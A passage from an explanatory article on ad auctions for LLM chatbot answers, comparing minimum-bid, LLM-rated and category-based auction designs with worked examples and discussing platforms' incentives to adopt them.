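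Finally, the model assumes that ads always make the service worse, whereas well-chosen ads seemed to help keep people on Facebook. It also assumes that an ad is worth the same to advertisers whichever user sees it. If advertisers value richer users more, a platform could be tempted to put ads on its expensive plans too.

### Auctions that can turn ads away

Other researchers have tried to build protection for users into the ad auction. In *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026), released in May, ads compete with organic material, such as a Wikipedia page, for influence over each part of an answer. Every ad must meet a minimum bid.

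Minimum bid = value of the organic material ÷ relevance of the ad

Suppose the organic material has a value of 30 cents in the auction. The minimum bid per click is then $1.50 for an ad with a relevance of 0.2 and $6 for one with a relevance of 0.05. A $2 bid is enough for the first ad to be shown, but a $4 bid isn't enough for the second, even if no other advertiser wants the place. The minimum rises when the organic material is more relevant, so a good organic result keeps ads out. Under cannibalisation, by contrast, the company has a reason not to show good organic results.

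The auction then picks at random among the remaining ads and the organic material, with higher bids and greater relevance improving the odds. A setting controls how much the bids count. Han and Dai prove that advertisers do best by bidding what a click is worth to them and don't lose money on average by taking part. They also prove that an ad clears the minimum only if it raises the sum of its value to the advertiser and the value of the organic material.

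Those guarantees protect users less than the name suggests. The experiments measured an answer's quality by how similar it was in meaning to one without ads. An answer that recommends a worse hotel could still score as nearly identical. The ad also influences the text of the answer, unlike ChatGPT's ads, which are separate from it.

*LERA* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, takes a simpler approach. Software narrows the advertisers to a short list, and an LLM then rates how well each ad, and the option of "no ad", fits the conversation. The auction multiplies each rating by the advertiser's bid and gives "no ad" a fixed bid of 1.

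| Option | LLM's rating | Bid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ad | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Hotel | 0.3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Car hire | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 |

In this invented case the hotel wins, although the LLM rated showing no ad as the best option. If the hotel had bid 1.5, its score would have been 0.45 and the user would have seen no ad. The protection therefore depends on how high bids usually are. If every advertiser doubled its bid, ads would appear more often without being any more relevant.

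The LLM seems to help with relevance. In a test with 100 invented advertisers, a small LLM chose the right ad 73% of the time, compared with 56% to 63% for software that only compared the meanings of texts. Under certain assumptions, advertisers again do best by bidding honestly. But the LLM judges each ad by a description of the product, which may be dishonest even when the bid is honest. In the tests of context hints for ads like ChatGPT's, such text moved ads up the ranking.

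Xu and colleagues' auction sells spaces for ads within a finished answer. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, so they never see the user's question. The auction tries to maximize "social welfare", meaning the sum of the advertisers' and the platform's gains. Because this measure leaves out users, an auction could score very well while filling answers with ads that nobody wants to read.

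### Why a platform might not adopt them

An auction that turns away paying advertisers gives up immediate revenue. Han and Dai write that their minimum bid is mainly meant to preserve quality rather than maximize revenue. Their method earned more revenue per ad than an earlier one, but a platform that earns more per ad can still earn less in total if it shows fewer ads, as when it sells one ad at $2 instead of two at $1.50 each.

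The platform would also set the value of the organic material. If it started with a high value and lowered it when revenue fell short, more ads would get in. Outsiders would find the change hard to detect, just as advertisers found it hard to detect changes to Google's pricing knobs.

Google cut its mobile ad load after long experiments showed that fewer ads were better for its business. A platform would have a similar business reason to adopt Han and Dai's minimum bid if equally long experiments showed that better answers kept enough people coming back to make up for the lost ad revenue.
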